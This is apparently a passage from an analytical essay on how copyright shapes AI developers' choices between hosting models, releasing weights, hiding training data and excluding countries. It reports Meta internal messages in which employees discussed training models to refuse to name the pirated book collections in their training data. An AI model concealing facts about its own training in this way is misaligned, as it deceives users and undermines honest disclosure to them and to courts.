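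Meta made a similar distinction between music and books. In June 2023, it published the weights of MusicGen, which it had trained on 20,000 hours of licensed music. That same year, it decided to train Llama on pirated books. This suggests that Meta took copyright in recordings more seriously, or found recordings easier to license. Three companies control most of the world's hit recordings, so they can combine thousands of claims in one suit, and a developer can license a large catalog from only a few sellers. Book rights are spread among more owners, as Meta found when it tried to license them.

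Suno and its competitor Udio hosted their generators from the start. Both sell subscriptions, which is enough to explain that choice without copyright. The major record companies sued both in 2024. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner settled with both companies the next month. The licenses that followed the lawsuits have made it harder to publish the weights.

Udio's agreement with Universal required it to keep users' creations inside its own service and add filtering and fingerprinting. Suno agreed with Warner to replace its existing models with licensed ones and to restrict song downloads. A company can't enforce terms like these on people who run its model on their own computers. In these cases, copyright favors hosting over releasing weights through contracts, because the record companies license the training on condition that the developer keeps control of the outputs.

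### Keeping the training data secret

Developers can also publish the weights and stop naming the books they trained on. When Meta introduced the first Llama model in February 2023, its paper listed Books3 as part of the training data. The authors who sued Meta that July relied on this disclosure in their complaint. The paper on Llama 2, published the same month, described the data only as "a new mix of data from publicly available sources".

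The lawsuit probably did not cause that change, because Meta must have nearly finished the Llama 2 paper when the authors sued. Competition is another possible reason. OpenAI had already refused to describe GPT-4's training data in March 2023, citing competition as well as safety.

Better evidence comes from Meta's internal messages, which became public in *Kadrey* and were reported by TechCrunch in February 2025. One message listed conditions for training on LibGen, a shadow library, including that Meta would remove files clearly marked as pirated or stolen and would not disclose that it had used the collection. Employees also discussed training the models to refuse certain requests, such as reproducing the first pages of a *Harry Potter* book or naming the e-book collections in the training data. Legal risk affected what Meta told the public and how it trained its models to answer, but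 Meta still released the weights.

Developers that publish weights now commonly keep their training data secret. According to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, Moonshot released Kimi K3 with its code and an account of how it collected the training datasets, but not the datasets themselves. Atkinson calls Meta, Mistral, Alibaba and Stability AI "mostly closed" for similar reasons, in contrast to nonprofits that also share their data. Apertus is an exception, because its developers published the scripts that rebuild its training set.

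Customers may not object to secrecy about training data. Reed Smith warns businesses that a developer's disclosure of its training data doesn't mean it had a license for that data, and that information about unlicensed training could increase the businesses' own risk. A company that knows the model it uses was trained on pirated novels would find it harder to claim innocence if the model reproduced one. A developer that discloses its training data may therefore lose customers to one that discloses nothing.

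But keeping training data secret protects a publisher of weights less than it protects a hosting company, because authors can test published weights for their books. Secrecy helps more against claims over books that left no trace in the weights, but only until a court orders the developer to hand over its records. The EU's AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models, including open-source ones, to publish a summary of their training content.

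### Leaving countries out

Developers can try to limit their exposure by choosing where to offer a model. In its 2024 annual report, Meta warned that it might adjust its products in some jurisdictions if AI rules differed. The passage mentions intellectual property along with data protection and export controls. Meta had already done this with Llama 3.2, released in September 2024. Its license gave people living in the European Union and companies based there no rights in the models that process images.

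Meta blamed the unpredictability of European regulation for excluding Europeans, and press reports pointed to data protection law. Copyright in memorized books is a poor explanation, because the exclusion did not apply to the text models. A company worried mainly about books would have withheld Llama 3.1 70B first, since researchers found that it had memorized the most, but Europeans could still get a license for it.

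Tencent went further with HunyuanVideo, a video generator it released in December 2024. Its license does not apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea. The license gives no reason for these exclusions, and AI regulation, data protection and copyright could each have contributed.

A license that excludes users in Germany has little practical effect once the weights are published. Someone in Munich can download a copy that another user has posted, whatever the license allows. The exclusion may still help the developer argue that it never offered the model to the German public, but a court might ask what the developer did to enforce it. The exclusion also wouldn't protect a German company that had installed the weights if GEMA found one of its songs in them.

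Developers that host their models can enforce geographic limits much more effectively than those that release weights, as OpenAI did when it withdrew GPT-4 from ChatGPT in Germany. A company that keeps its weights on foreign servers also avoids secondary infringement in England. Territorial differences in copyright law therefore give developers a stronger reason to host their models than to release weights only in certain countries.

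### Developers beyond the courts' reach

American companies often argue that copyright law could let China take the lead in AI. In March 2025, OpenAI told the White House that the race for AI would be "effectively over" if Chinese developers had unrestricted access to data and American companies lost fair use. Zuckerberg made a related point in August 2026, when he defended distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another. *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (Chan, 2026) quotes him as saying "you can learn from anything you can observe". Both arguments are about training, so they would apply equally to a company that never published any weights.

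A developer in Beijing has a practical advantage. An author who wins in California may be unable to collect damages from a company with no American assets, and a German injunction is hard to enforce in China. Such a developer could train on pirated books without expecting to pay a settlement like Anthropic's, and release the weights without worrying much about memorization. Releasing the weights may be safer than hosting the model abroad, because a release requires no foreign servers or subscribers for a claimant to target.

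The advantage has limits. Foreign companies that sell AI services to Americans can be sued in American courts, as Disney sued the Singapore company Nanonoble. China also enforces copyright. In February 2024, a Guangzhou court held the operator of an AI image service liable for pictures of the Japanese superhero Ultraman. Governments can also restrict foreign models directly. Within a day of Kimi K3's release, Feng (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* that people in Silicon Valley were debating whether to ban Chinese open models. The debate was about China's progress in AI, and a ban would hurt Moonshot more than most copyright judgments could.

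Meta and Amazon both released large open models in the last quarter of 2026, so copyright has not so far left open release to Chinese companies alone. In Amazon's own tests, Ergo scored 74.2 percent on a set of software tasks, and Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 percent. A gap that small could have many causes, and nothing in the results links it to books.

Kimi K3's American customers are easier to sue than its developer, Moonshot. If American courts decide that weights can be copies and the model turns out to contain a protected novel, the novelist could, without pursuing Moonshot in China, sue an American company that installed the model.
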